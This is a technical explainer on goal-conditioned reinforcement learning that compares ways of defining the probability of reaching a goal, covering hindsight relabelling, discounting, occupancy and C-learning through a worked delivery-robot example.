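# Goal-reaching probability as the value function in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

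## Agents that are rewarded only for reaching a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, and designers can base it on anything they can measure, such as points in a game, distance covered or fuel burnt. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent is given a goal, such as a room to drive to or a spot on a table where a box should end up, and its reward depends only on whether it reaches that goal. The agent learns to estimate, before each action, a value that is roughly its chance of reaching the goal, reduced the longer it is expected to take. It uses this estimate to choose every action, so its behavior depends on what the estimate includes and leaves out.

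### A robot on a small map

A delivery robot moves around a building whose floor is a grid of squares. The robot's *state* is the square it is on, and its *actions* are moves north, south, east and west. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. On dry floor, every move succeeds. The goal is the loading dock, three moves east of the start, but the first square on that route is wet and lies at the top of a staircase. When the robot moves east from that square, it gets across with probability 0.8 and slides down the stairs with probability 0.2. It cannot climb back up, so the bottom of the stairs is a *dead end*, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. The other route starts with a move north, takes seven moves and is dry all the way.

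A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, state by state and action by action. The robot gets a reward of 1 when it arrives at the dock, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other moment. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards worth more than late ones: a reward that arrives after t steps counts for γ^t of its face value. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards after this markdown. With γ = 0.9, a trajectory that reaches the dock in three moves has a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. Seven moves give 0.9⁷, about 0.478, and a trajectory that ends at the foot of the stairs gives 0. (Many papers start the count one step later, which multiplies all these returns by the same constant and changes no decision.)

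The *value function* V(s) is the average return from state s onwards under a given policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. Both are easiest to work out backwards from the goal. The last square before the dock has a value of 0.9. Driving on from the wet square leads to that last square four times in five, so this move has a Q-value of 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.648. One step earlier, at the start, the move east has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.648, about 0.583, against 0.478 for the move north. The policy with the highest value therefore goes east, which saves four moves but carries a one-in-five risk of the stairs.

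A real agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities. *Q-learning*, a standard method, works without them by updating an estimate after every move. The agent takes γ times its highest current Q-value for the state it has landed in (or γ itself, if it has arrived) and shifts its old estimate for the move part of the way towards that number. Over many attempts, value spreads backwards from the dock across the map, one square at a time. If the map is too large for a table of Q-values, a neural network replaces the table.

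### One policy for many goals

Q-values learned for one destination are no use if tomorrow's delivery goes to the print room. A *goal-conditioned policy* avoids starting over by choosing each action based on both the current state and the commanded goal. The Q-function also takes the goal as an input and becomes Q(s, a, g), the score of action a in state s for an agent trying to reach g. The learned version of this function is called the *critic*.

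*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for goals that change over time. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, explains how it works. DG-learning uses no reward and instead estimates DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent first takes action a. After a move from s to s′, the algorithm shifts this estimate towards 1 plus the smallest DG value at s′ for the same goal. This update doesn't depend on which goal the agent was pursuing, so a single move can update the estimates for every goal. For example, when a delivery robot moves towards the dock, it can also update its estimate of the number of steps to the print room. With these additional updates, DG-learning learned to reach changing goals from an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning. The drawback was that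 the table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, which comes to 400 million entries for 10,000 squares and four moves.

Counting steps is also a poor measure in the staircase example. If a fifth of the attempts to cross the wet floor never reach the goal, the average number of steps is infinite, so that route scores worse than any safe detour, however long. The average discounted reward stays finite because an attempt that never arrives contributes 0. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) still describes the goal-conditioned value both ways, as a distance in steps or as a scaled probability. The two rank actions the same way in a deterministic environment, but they can rank them differently when chance can keep the agent from arriving, as it does at the staircase.

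*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced Kaelbling's table with neural networks. In its main design, one network turns the state into a list of numbers, a second does the same for the goal, and the two lists are combined into a value, for instance by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Similar goals can then share what the networks have learned, so the networks can estimate values for goals that never came up in training. In Lava World, a grid with blocks that are deadly to touch, training on half of the possible goals gave usable values for the other half. In a maze of four rooms, training on goals in three rooms was enough to reach goals in the fourth. The reward was the same as the delivery robot's, 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. However, the networks were given correct values for the training goals in these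 tests, while a robot in an unfamiliar building has to discover them by trial and error.

### Why the reward is sparse

A reward that is zero everywhere except when the agent reaches the goal is a *sparse reward*. A designer could also reward progress, for example by the metre, but would then have to define progress. Straight-line distance to the dock is a poor measure in a building with walls. The OpenAI paper *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier brick-stacking robot whose cost function had five fairly complicated terms, all of which needed careful weighting. That function covered only one task, and a policy that accepts thousands of goals needs a measure of progress that is right for all of them.

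With a sparse reward, the designer only has to define what counts as reaching the goal. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define the reward in terms of the probability of being at the goal at the next step. This appeals to them because no person has to specify a distance metric. Andrychowicz and colleagues specified a little more by hand. They set a tolerance around the target and chose a *goal map*, the function that determines which features of a state count towards having reached the goal. For their robot arm, the state included the angles and velocities of all the joints, but the goal map kept only the position of the object, so the arm could finish in any posture.

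They also tried shaped rewards, which reward progress toward the goal, using several formulas based on the distance between object and target. The agent learned none of their three tasks. They suggest this happened because the formulas differed a good deal from the actual test of success, and because they penalized a clumsy first push, so some agents learned to leave the box alone. The failure of simple formulas on three tasks does not prove that shaped rewards cannot work, and the paper acknowledges that more elaborate ones had succeeded elsewhere. However, *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still describes effective shaping signals as challenging to design.

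With a sparse reward, the agent learns almost nothing from an attempt that misses the goal. Q-learning has no value to spread backwards until the agent first reaches the goal, which may never happen. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row of n bits, and the agent must reach a target row within n moves. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that flips bits at random will in practice never succeed. More varied exploration does not help much because there is too much space to explore. Blier and Ollivier (2021) give the general rule for continuous spaces in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*. If the agent's motion is noisy in n dimensions and success means coming within a distance ε of the target, the chance of success shrinks in proportion to ε^n. With ε at a tenth and six dimensions, ε^n is one millionth.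 In their experiments, the method of Schaul and colleagues stopped learning at six dimensions.

### Learning from missed goals

Andrychowicz and colleagues start from a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. As an attempt to score it was a failure, but the same shot would have gone in if the net had stood further to the right. *Hindsight relabelling* makes a training procedure out of this observation:

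1. The agent sets out for a goal g and produces a trajectory, which usually misses.
2. It stores every move in a memory together with g and the reward, which is the ordinary procedure.
3. It stores the same move again with a substitute goal, one that the trajectory did reach, and recalculates the reward as if that had been the command.
4. The critic trains on samples from this memory, original and relabelled moves together.

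The swap is possible because the commanded goal influences which actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them, a fact Kaelbling had already used. The swap requires an *off-policy* algorithm, such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another.

A neural-network version of Q-learning solved the bit puzzle with up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The robot tasks were pushing a box across a table, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The agent learned none of these without relabelling, but with it the success rate in simulation was close to perfect on all three. Half of the training attempts at lifting began with the box already in the gripper, which made the task easier to learn. Relabelling worked best with four or eight substitute goals per move, taken from later states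 in the same attempt. On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise added to the position readings.

Their reward was −1 for every step before the goal and 0 at the goal. With a discount factor γ, this objective is equivalent to the delivery robot's. An agent that reaches the goal after T steps and stays there has a return of −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which increases exactly when γ^T does.

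However, relabelling biases the critic's estimates when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose five robots head for the dock across the wet floor, four arrive and one falls, and each robot's final square becomes its substitute goal. For the dock as goal, the memory now holds eight records of a robot arriving, four original and four relabelled, but only one of a robot falling. The relabelled record of the fall has "foot of the stairs" as its goal, so it counts as a success. A critic trained on this memory estimates the risk of falling as one in nine instead of one in five, and the value of setting off east as 0.648 instead of 0.583.

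Blier and Ollivier prove that relabelling is free of this bias in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable from everywhere. Many robot simulations meet these conditions, which may explain why the method does so well in them. In random environments, relabelling can overrate lucky outcomes. In their extreme example, an extra action moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there. An agent trained with hindsight relabelling learns to choose that action every time, because relabelling treats wherever the agent landed as its goal and so counts every move as a success. The bias is harmless as long as the better route still gets the higher value. It matters more when the critic's output is read as an actual probability of success, which later methods such as C-learning try to estimate directly.

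### Current uses, and an open question

Recent uses are mostly in robot manipulation. *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026) raised the rate at which a real air-hockey robot hit commanded goals from 25% to 60%, without human demonstrations or a hand-made progress reward. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives robot arms their goals in words. Its critic approximates the logarithm of the discounted probability of fulfilling the instruction, and the team tested the system on 14 real-world tasks. Outside robotics, *PPAAS* (2025) applies a goal-conditioned agent to sizing analog circuits.

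A robot trained only on whether it succeeds or fails can have a value function that isn't the probability of reaching the goal. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot model using labels that recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. Its value function counts the steps left until success and assigns a large negative number to failure, with no discounting. The value therefore combines expected duration with a failure penalty, and the probability of success can't be calculated from it without further information.

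*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) trains a robot on contact-heavy tasks in the real world and also rewards it only for completing the task, but a human operator can step in during training when the robot enters an unsafe state. The delivery robot has no such operator. Falling down the stairs lowers the value of going east, because a robot at the foot of the stairs delivers nothing. But if the value is the chance of success, events that don't affect that chance don't change the value. For example, knocking over a vase on the last square before the dock doesn't lower the value if the robot is still just as likely to reach the dock.

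## What "the probability of reaching the goal" can mean

The delivery robot's first move east has a value of 0.583, but a robot that makes this move reaches the dock with probability 0.8. Research papers call both quantities the probability of reaching the goal. They also use the name for the share of time the agent spends at the goal, and for a fourth quantity that exists only in continuous spaces and can be larger than 1. These quantities can rank the same policies differently, so it matters which one a critic has learned.

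### Arriving at all, and arriving before a deadline

The *hitting time* T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, and it is infinite if the agent never does. The *ever-reach probability* is the chance that T is finite. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) write it as the sum of the chances of first arriving at step 1, at step 2, and so on. In a dead end, this probability is 0 under every policy. The delivery robot's ever-reach probability is 0.8 if it goes east and 1 if it goes north. Speed doesn't affect this probability, so it would also be 1 for a safe route of seven thousand moves.

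The *discounted hitting value*, which is the delivery robot's value function, is the average of γ^T, where an attempt that never arrives contributes 0. It is also a true probability, but of a different event, which is reaching the goal before a random deadline. Suppose the robot's battery fails with probability 1 − γ before each move, whatever the robot does. The robot then survives the T moves it needs with probability γ^T, and the average of γ^T over all possible trajectories is its overall chance of arriving before the battery fails. The number of moves the robot completes before the failure has a geometric distribution, with probability (1 − γ)γ^d of exactly d moves. With γ = 0.9, the robot completes nine moves on average, but fewer than seven in just over half of all attempts. The dry route takes seven moves, so its value is only 0.478 even though nothing on the route itself can go wrong.

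The same reading works for any reward. *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, rescales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the attempt continues with probability γ. If it stops, it ends in a success state with probability equal to the current reward, and otherwise in a failure state. The probability of ending in the success state is then (1 − γ) times the ordinary discounted return, so every discounted problem is an ever-reach problem with random stops. The conversion is less useful for training. On a grid of 48 squares beside a cliff, ordinary Q-learning on the original problem soon succeeded every time, but four goal-reaching methods struggled to match it on the converted problem, where the random stops add a lot of noise to the agent's experience.

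### Being at the goal when time runs out

The *discounted occupancy* of a goal g is

(1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = g), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where s_t is the state after t steps. The weight (1 − γ)γ^t is the probability that the deadline falls after exactly t steps. Occupancy is therefore the chance that the agent is at the goal when the deadline falls, while the hitting value is the chance that it has been there by then. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, give this reading of occupancy, which their method estimates by training a classifier.

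The two quantities are equal if the agent stays at the goal once it has arrived. ICLR Blogposts' proof takes three steps:

1. For an agent that stays, being at the goal at step t is the same as having arrived by step t. The occupancy is therefore (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(T ≤ t).
2. Group the terms by arrival time. An arrival at step h contributes its probability P(T = h) to every later term, so its total weight is (1 − γ)(γ^h + γ^(h+1) + …).
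3. The sum in the last bracket is γ^h/(1 − γ), so the weight is γ^h. What remains is Σ γ^h P(T = h), the average of γ^T.

An agent that may leave the goal after reaching it gets a lower value. Its arrival at step h contributes γ^h times the share of the remaining discounted time that it spends at the goal, and this share is below 1 if there is any chance of leaving. In an example from the C-learning paper, an agent leaves a state with probability one half at each step and never returns. Its share is (2 − 2γ)/(2 − γ), or about 0.18 at γ = 0.9.

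### Three policies and three rankings

Policy A reaches the goal at step 2 and leaves for good one step later. Policy B reaches it at step 10 and stays. Policy C reaches it at step 2 with probability one half and stays, and otherwise never arrives. With γ = 0.9, they score as follows:

| Policy | Ever-reach probability | Discounted hitting value | Discounted occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: step 2, then leaves | 1 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
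| B: step 10, then stays | 1 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| C: step 2 half the time, then stays | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

A's hitting value is 0.9² = 0.81, and its occupancy is a tenth of that, 0.081, because only one step at the goal counts. B scores 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 on both discounted measures, and C scores half of 0.9², or 0.405, on both. A and B tie for first by ever-reach probability. The order is A, C, B by hitting value and C, B, A by occupancy.

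C scores higher than B on both discounted measures, although B never fails and C fails half the time. Under the deadline interpretation, B is so slow that time usually runs out before it arrives. B overtakes C when γ¹⁰ > γ²/2, or equivalently γ⁸ > 1/2, which requires a discount factor above about 0.917. At γ = 0.95, B scores 0.599 and C scores 0.451. The delivery robot's choice also changes as γ increases. It goes east past the stairs at γ = 0.9, but the dry route has the higher value when γ is above about 0.946.

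The discount factor therefore determines how much risk the agent accepts to save time, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. The results of the C-learning experiments were more sensitive to it than to any other setting. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine tuned it separately for each task, using values from 0.3 for a simulated hand to 0.99 for most of the other tasks. With a discount factor of 0.3, C would score 0.045 and B about 0.000006.

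The ranking of A and B reverses depending on whether staying at the goal counts, but this matters less for optimal policies than the table suggests. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) compares three objectives: occupancy, the hitting value with an optional cut-off after K steps, and being at the goal at exactly step K. It proves that the three can have different optimal policies in the same environment. In its example, an agent can cross a river by a jump that rarely succeeds or by a bridge that takes longer, and the better choice depends on the objective. If K is drawn from a geometric distribution, the exact-timing objective becomes occupancy, as the deadline reading implies.

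Modirshanechi and colleagues also prove that occupancy and the hitting value without a cut-off share an optimal policy. Once the agent reaches the goal, the best it can do from there doesn't depend on how it arrived, so the policy with the highest hitting value is also the best way to reach the goal when maximizing occupancy. If A could have stayed, an optimal agent would arrive at step 2 and stay, scoring 0.81 on both measures. This reasoning requires the goal to be one complete state, as they assume. It can fail when a goal map keeps only the robot's position. A robot that reaches the dock at full speed may be unable to stop there, and may then have to make a choice like the one between A and B.

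### Learning without a discount

As γ approaches 1, the hitting value approaches the ever-reach probability, but no single γ below 1 is high enough for every environment. If B needed 100 steps instead of 10, for example, it would overtake C only when γ was above 0.993. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) cites an earlier proof that no conversion to discounted rewards preserves the best policy for all ever-reach problems. Every discounted problem can, however, be converted into an ever-reach problem.

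An alternative is to set γ to 1, but Q-learning then loses its usual guarantee. Q-learning tries to find values that satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which sets each state's value equal to γ times the average value of the next state under the best action. When γ is below 1, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so every starting guess leads to the same solution, whereas the equation may have many solutions when γ is 1.

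Suppose a robot in a room can either wait, which leaves it in the room, or go through a door that leads to the goal with probability 3/4 and to a dead end otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the room's value V must equal the larger of 0.9V and 0.9 × 3/4, so V = 0.675. Without a discount, V must equal the larger of V and 3/4, which is true for every value from 3/4 to 1. If learning settles on 1, waiting looks better than the door, and the robot waits forever. Even with the correct value of 3/4, the two actions tie, and the robot never leaves if it always breaks the tie in favor of waiting.

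Kolobov and colleagues give an algorithm that deals with the extra solutions when the transition probabilities are known. It repeats the ordinary updates until the values stop changing, then builds a graph of all the actions that look best under those values. It searches this graph for traps, which are regions like the waiting room. If a trap has produced false values, the algorithm corrects them and starts the updates again.

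Chang and Bansal's learner has no access to transition probabilities, so they rule out traps in advance by assuming that the agent cannot stay forever in any region other than the states that end an attempt. Every attempt then ends eventually, and the expected time to the end can replace the discount in making the error shrink. If the longest expected time, over all policies and starting states, is 20 steps, each full round of exact updates shrinks the error by at least a twentieth, as a discount factor of 0.95 would, provided the error at each state is divided by that state's own longest expected time. The learner doesn't need these times. Its update is ordinary Q-learning without the discount and with values fixed at 1 at the goal and 0 at every other end state.

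They tested the method on nine benchmark problems and compared it with an earlier algorithm that estimates all the transition probabilities. The better of their two versions stores each attempt and updates the values of its moves in reverse order, so a single success can affect the estimates all the way back to the start. This version got the error at the start state below 0.01 on all nine problems. The earlier algorithm kept it there on only two, after 28 million and 930 million samples, where the new one needed five and seven.

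Those two problems are unusually easy for reverse updating, because the best ever-reach probability is 1 and one successful attempt sets the values along its path. The method needed about 10,000 samples where the best probability was about 0.55, and about 10 million on one problem where it was 0.5. The version without reverse updates still had the largest possible error after 280 million samples on a problem whose goal is at least 76 steps from the start. Three of the nine problems contained traps, which Chang and Bansal removed beforehand by merging each one into a single state. This requires a map of which moves can lead where, and a robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't have one.

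Chang and Bansal also give an example that has an ever-reach probability but no shortest-path solution. One action leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and another with probability 3/4, and both otherwise lead to a dead end. The best ever-reach probability is 3/4, but a shortest-path problem, by its standard definition, requires some policy that is certain to reach the goal, and here there is none. In a second example, one action reaches the goal at once and another reaches it through a chain of k intermediate states. Both have an ever-reach probability of 1, so an agent that maximizes this probability has no reason to take the direct route. The discounted hitting value ranks the better action higher in both examples. At γ = 0.9, the values are 0.45 and 0.675 in the first example, and 0.9 and 0.9^(k+1) in the second. The drawback is that discounting also makes the trade between speed and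 certainty that put C ahead of B.

### Goals in continuous spaces

A robot on a grid can be exactly on the dock's square, but a real robot's position is continuous and its wheels slip a little at random. The probability that it is ever at exactly 3 metres is zero. Eysenbach and colleagues point out in the C-learning paper that if the reward is 1 only for an exact match with the goal, the true Q-value is zero for every action under every policy. Even a perfectly trained critic would then give the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

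One fix is to accept any position within a distance ε of the goal, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did with a hand-set tolerance. The Q-value is then proportional to the discounted probability of being within ε of the goal, which is no longer zero but depends on ε.

A *density* removes this dependence. It is the chance of being in the ball divided by the size of the ball, in the limit as the ball shrinks to a point. Suppose that when the deadline falls, the robot is equally likely to be anywhere along half a metre of corridor. The probability that it is within 1 centimetre of a given point is 4%, and the probability that it is within 1 millimetre is 0.4%. These intervals are 2 centimetres and 2 millimetres long, so dividing each probability by its interval's length gives the same density, 2 per metre, or 0.02 per centimetre.

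A density can be used to choose actions, even though it isn't a probability: it can exceed 1, and its value changes with the unit of length. If one action gives a density of 2 at the goal and another gives 1, the first makes the robot twice as likely to be close to the goal at the deadline. The success rates could be 90% and 45%, or 2% and 1%, depending on how close the robot must be to count as having reached the goal, so the density alone doesn't give a success rate.

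In continuous spaces, Eysenbach and colleagues' work on contrastive learning defines the reward as the probability density of reaching the goal at the next step, multiplied by 1 − γ. They prove that the resulting Q-function equals the discounted occupancy density of the goal, and they describe the objective as going to the goal and staying there. Q-learning with hindsight relabelling does not estimate this density if the episode ends at the goal. The C-learning paper points out that these Q-values always lie between 0 and 1, while a density has no upper limit.

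### Formulas that do not quite match

The C-learning paper also mixes these quantities up when it turns occupancy into a reward problem on a grid. Its text gives a reward of 1 at the goal and ends the episode when the agent arrives, which describes the hitting value. The formula that follows sums γ^t P(s_t = g) over all steps and sets the result equal to the occupancy divided by 1 − γ, which is correct only if the episode continues and every later visit earns another reward. With γ = 0.9, A, B and C score 0.81, 0.349 and 0.405 according to the text but 0.81, 3.49 and 4.05 according to the formula, so A falls from first place to last. When the paper later introduces the small ball, it multiplies by 1 − γ where the same sum requires dividing by it.

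Papers also start counting at different steps. C-learning's definition of occupancy begins with the next state and gives it the weight (1 − γ)γ, so its weights add up to γ instead of 1, as they should. Its sampling formula begins with the current state, and its recursive formula gives the next state the full weight 1 − γ. ICLR Blogposts start from the current state. Modirshanechi and colleagues write the hitting value with γ^(T−1), which raises B from 0.349 to 0.387. None of these choices changes the ranking of policies that start away from the goal, but they do change the numbers, which matters when interpreting a critic's output as a chance of success.

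### Goal-reaching rewards and quadratic costs

Control engineers have long used a different objective to steer a system to a target. At every step they charge a cost equal to the squared distance from the target, and the controller minimizes the total. Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, ask why goal-reaching rewards often do better than such quadratic costs on hard tasks. They put both objectives in a similar form, with d_t as the distance to the target at step t:

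- quadratic: exp(−½ Σ γ^t d_t²)
- goal-reaching: Σ γ^t exp(−½ d_t²)

The bell-shaped term exp(−½ d_t²) is close to 1 near the target and close to 0 far away, so it acts as a soft-edged version of the small ball. The quadratic objective multiplies one factor per step. If the system starts 10 units from the target, the first factor is about 2 × 10⁻²², and later steps cannot raise the product above that. The goal-reaching objective is a sum, in which steps far from the target add almost nothing. A system that arrives at step T and stays there earns about γ^T/(1 − γ), which is the hitting value divided by 1 − γ.

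The tiny product is weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers minimize the sum of squares directly, and that sum does not vanish. The more important difference is how much each objective rewards progress at different distances. Moving from 10 units away to 9 lowers the quadratic cost of a step by 9.5, while covering the last unit lowers it by only 0.5. The first move barely increases the goal-reaching objective, and the last increases it by 0.39. A controller with a quadratic cost therefore gains most by avoiding large distances, even on tasks where it must first move away from the target to reach it.

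Lawrence and Mesbah's main theorem relates the two objectives using the fact that an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. A policy that does well on the quadratic objective therefore has a guaranteed minimum score on the goal-reaching one, but a good goal-reaching score doesn't guarantee a good quadratic one. They also show that for a linear system with random noise, the best goal-reaching action is not a linear function of the state. The linear-quadratic regulator, the standard controller for such systems, is linear, so it is never optimal for the goal-reaching objective. It is still optimal for the quadratic objective, so the result shows that the objectives differ, not that either is better.

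Two simulated tests provide more of the evidence for the goal-reaching objective. In the first, a controller had to swing up a double pendulum and balance it, with a perfect model and no noise. Lawrence and Mesbah trained it with each objective and with two optimizers. The controller balanced the pendulum consistently only when trained with the goal-reaching objective and the more advanced optimizer. With the quadratic objective and the same optimizer, it balanced the pendulum briefly. Neither objective was good enough with the simpler optimizer. The result therefore depended on both the objective and the optimizer, and training covered only the first 75 time steps.

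The second test was a chemical reactor with unknown reaction rates and noisy measurements. Agents with the goal-reaching reward spent more time near the target concentration if they had trained under this uncertainty, while agents with the quadratic reward performed about the same either way. Lawrence and Mesbah measured time near the target with the same bell-shaped function that inspired the goal-reaching reward. This measure favours the agents that trained on that reward, but it doesn't obviously explain why only they gained from training under uncertainty.

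The bell shape also means that once a system is far from the target, straying farther barely changes its score. Suppose two systems reach the target at the same step and stay there, but one strayed 10 units from it beforehand and the other 50. Their goal-reaching scores are practically equal, but the second has a far higher quadratic cost. Quadratic costs usually also penalize control effort, such as the power a motor draws, while the goal-reaching objective has no such term.

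## C-learning: estimating the future with a classifier

In continuous spaces, an agent can compare actions by the goal's occupancy density, but Q-learning with hindsight relabelling doesn't estimate that density. Fitting it directly is difficult when a state has dozens of coordinates. In C-learning, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine estimate it indirectly with a *classifier*, a network that answers a yes-or-no question with a number between 0 and 1. The question is whether a given state comes from the future that follows an action or from a random moment in the agent's experience. (Naderian and colleagues use the name C-learning for a different method, which estimates the chance of arriving within a given number of steps.)

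### From a yes-or-no question to a density

The classifier trains on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. For a positive example, the agent picks a state s and the action a taken there from its memory, draws a delay from the geometric distribution, and looks up the state that many steps later in the same trajectory. For a negative example, it pairs s and a with a state drawn at random from the whole memory.

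Let p⁺(x | s, a) be the discounted occupancy of a state x after action a in state s, and let p(x) be the frequency of x among the random states. By Bayes' rule, the best possible output is

C(s, a, x) = p⁺(x | s, a) / (p⁺(x | s, a) + p(x)).

The *odds*, C/(1 − C), then equal p⁺(x | s, a)/p(x), so multiplying the odds by p(x) gives the occupancy. In a continuous space, p⁺(x | s, a) and p(x) are both densities, so their units cancel in the ratio.

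Suppose the goal makes up 2% of the random states. If one action gives it an occupancy of 0.08 and another gives it 0.02, the classifier's ideal outputs are 0.08/0.10 = 0.8 and 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. The odds are 4 and 1, so the first action makes the goal four times as common in the agent's future as it is among the random states. Because p(x) is the same for both actions, the agent can choose the one with the higher output without knowing p(x).

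Without p(x), however, the output can't be read as a chance of success. An output of 0.8 could also come from an occupancy of 0.004 for a goal that makes up 0.1% of the memory. If the delivery robot stays at the dock after arriving, and the count starts from the next state, going east has an occupancy of 0.648 and going north has 0.531. If the dock makes up a tenth of the memory, the ideal outputs are 0.87 for going east, which succeeds four times in five, and 0.84 for going north, which always succeeds.

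### Learning from another policy's experience

The simplest version of the method, Monte Carlo C-learning, trains the classifier to maximize the average of

log C(s, a, x⁺) + log(1 − C(s, a, x⁻)),

where x⁺ is the positive example and x⁻ the negative one. This works only if the memory comes from the policy whose future the agent wants to predict. A trajectory recorded on the way to the print room shows where a robot goes when its goal is the print room, which is little help in predicting trips to the dock. The agent would also have to discard its memory whenever its policy improved.

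The off-policy version avoids this by splitting the future into the next state and everything after it:

p⁺(x | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(s′ = x | s, a) + γ E[p⁺(x | s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the new policy would take there, and E is the average over both. A stored move already contains s′, so the first term is easy to sample. The second term calls for states from the new policy's future, which the agent has never recorded. C-learning uses a random state x from the memory instead and multiplies its contribution by an *importance weight*, a factor that corrects for sampling from the wrong distribution:

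w = p⁺(x | s′, a′) / p(x) = C(s′, a′, x) / (1 − C(s′, a′, x)).

This factor is the classifier's own odds at the next step, so the agent can calculate it without any new data. The full training objective is the average of

(1 − γ) log C(s, a, s′) + log(1 − C(s, a, x)) + γ w log C(s, a, x).

Training maximizes this objective while treating w as a fixed number. The random state x appears twice, once as a negative example with weight 1 and once as a positive example with weight γw. The two together are equivalent to one example with weight 1 + γw and a *soft label*, a target between 0 and 1, of γw/(1 + γw). For instance, if γ = 0.9 and the classifier's output at the next step is 0.8, then w is 4 and the soft label is 3.6/4.6, or about 0.78.

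The odds therefore follow a Bellman equation of their own. Writing O for the odds,

O(s, a, x) = (1 − γ) P(s′ = x | s, a)/p(x) + γ E[O(s′, a′, x)].

In the example, the goal is not the next state, so the odds one step earlier are 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which corresponds to an output of 0.78. The first term acts as a reward for reaching x at the next step, and it is larger for states that are rare in the memory. The agent never calculates this reward, because the training examples supply it in the right proportion. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the correct classifier if a table stores a separate value for every combination of state, action and queried state, but the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

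### Commanded goals, and what the classifier does not learn

A goal-conditioned policy behaves differently for each goal, so a classifier that predicted its whole future would need both the commanded goal g and the queried state x as inputs. To choose an action, though, the agent needs only the probability of reaching the commanded goal. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train the classifier only on cases where x and g are the same. The objective keeps its form, but the next action a′ now comes from the policy commanded to reach x. They train the policy to choose the actions with the highest log C(s, a, g). In the tabular setting, alternating these two steps converges to the optimal goal-reaching policy.

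This shortcut matters if someone wants to use the classifier to predict harm. Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely the delivery robot is to end up at the foot of the stairs on its way to the dock, and enters the foot of the stairs as x. For a robot that goes east towards the dock, the true occupancy is 0.18, because the robot slides there with probability 0.2 on its second move and then stays. But the classifier estimates the occupancy for a robot commanded to go to the foot of the stairs. Whenever that robot got across the wet square, it would turn back and try again until it slid, which gives an occupancy of about 0.51.

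If the policy and classifier are ideal, the answer is an upper limit, because no other command can make the robot occupy a state more than the command to go there. A very low value would therefore show that the robot can hardly reach the harmful state. A high value would show that the robot can reach it when commanded to, but not how often it does so on the way to the dock.

The goal-conditioned shortcut causes this gap, since the version for a single fixed policy learns about every state the policy visits. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) restores the second input. Its critic takes the commanded goal and the queried state separately, so it can estimate the occupancy of any state under any command. For the delivery robot, the correct estimate would be 0.18. Such estimates could also be used to predict costs, but the method's policy still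 maximizes only the occupancy of the commanded goal.

A goal map restricts the classifier further. In many of the C-learning experiments, the goal included only some of the state's coordinates, so the classifier estimated a density over those coordinates alone. In a task where a simulated hand moves a pen, for example, the goal was the pen's position but not its orientation. If the delivery robot's goals are only positions, the classifier has no input for a broken vase, and the engineer can't query it about one.

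### Tests against Q-learning

Eysenbach and colleagues tested how accurately the classifier predicts the future in an environment with continuous states. They used a grid of 25 squares in which the agent observes its position with random noise of up to half a square in each direction. Each observation still identifies the agent's square, so the true density can be calculated exactly. They measured error by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the predicted and true distributions match and grows as they diverge. They compared C-learning with relabelled Q-learning because Q-learning without relabelling learned a value of zero everywhere.

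In the first comparison, a randomly generated policy collected 100 trajectories of 100 steps each, and the methods had to predict the future states of that same policy. Both versions of C-learning did about equally well, and Q-learning's error was more than three times as large. In the second, one random policy collected the data and the methods had to predict the future states of another. Off-policy C-learning's divergence was only 14% lower than Q-learning's, and the Monte Carlo version did poorly, as expected. The second comparison is more relevant to an agent that learns from old experience.

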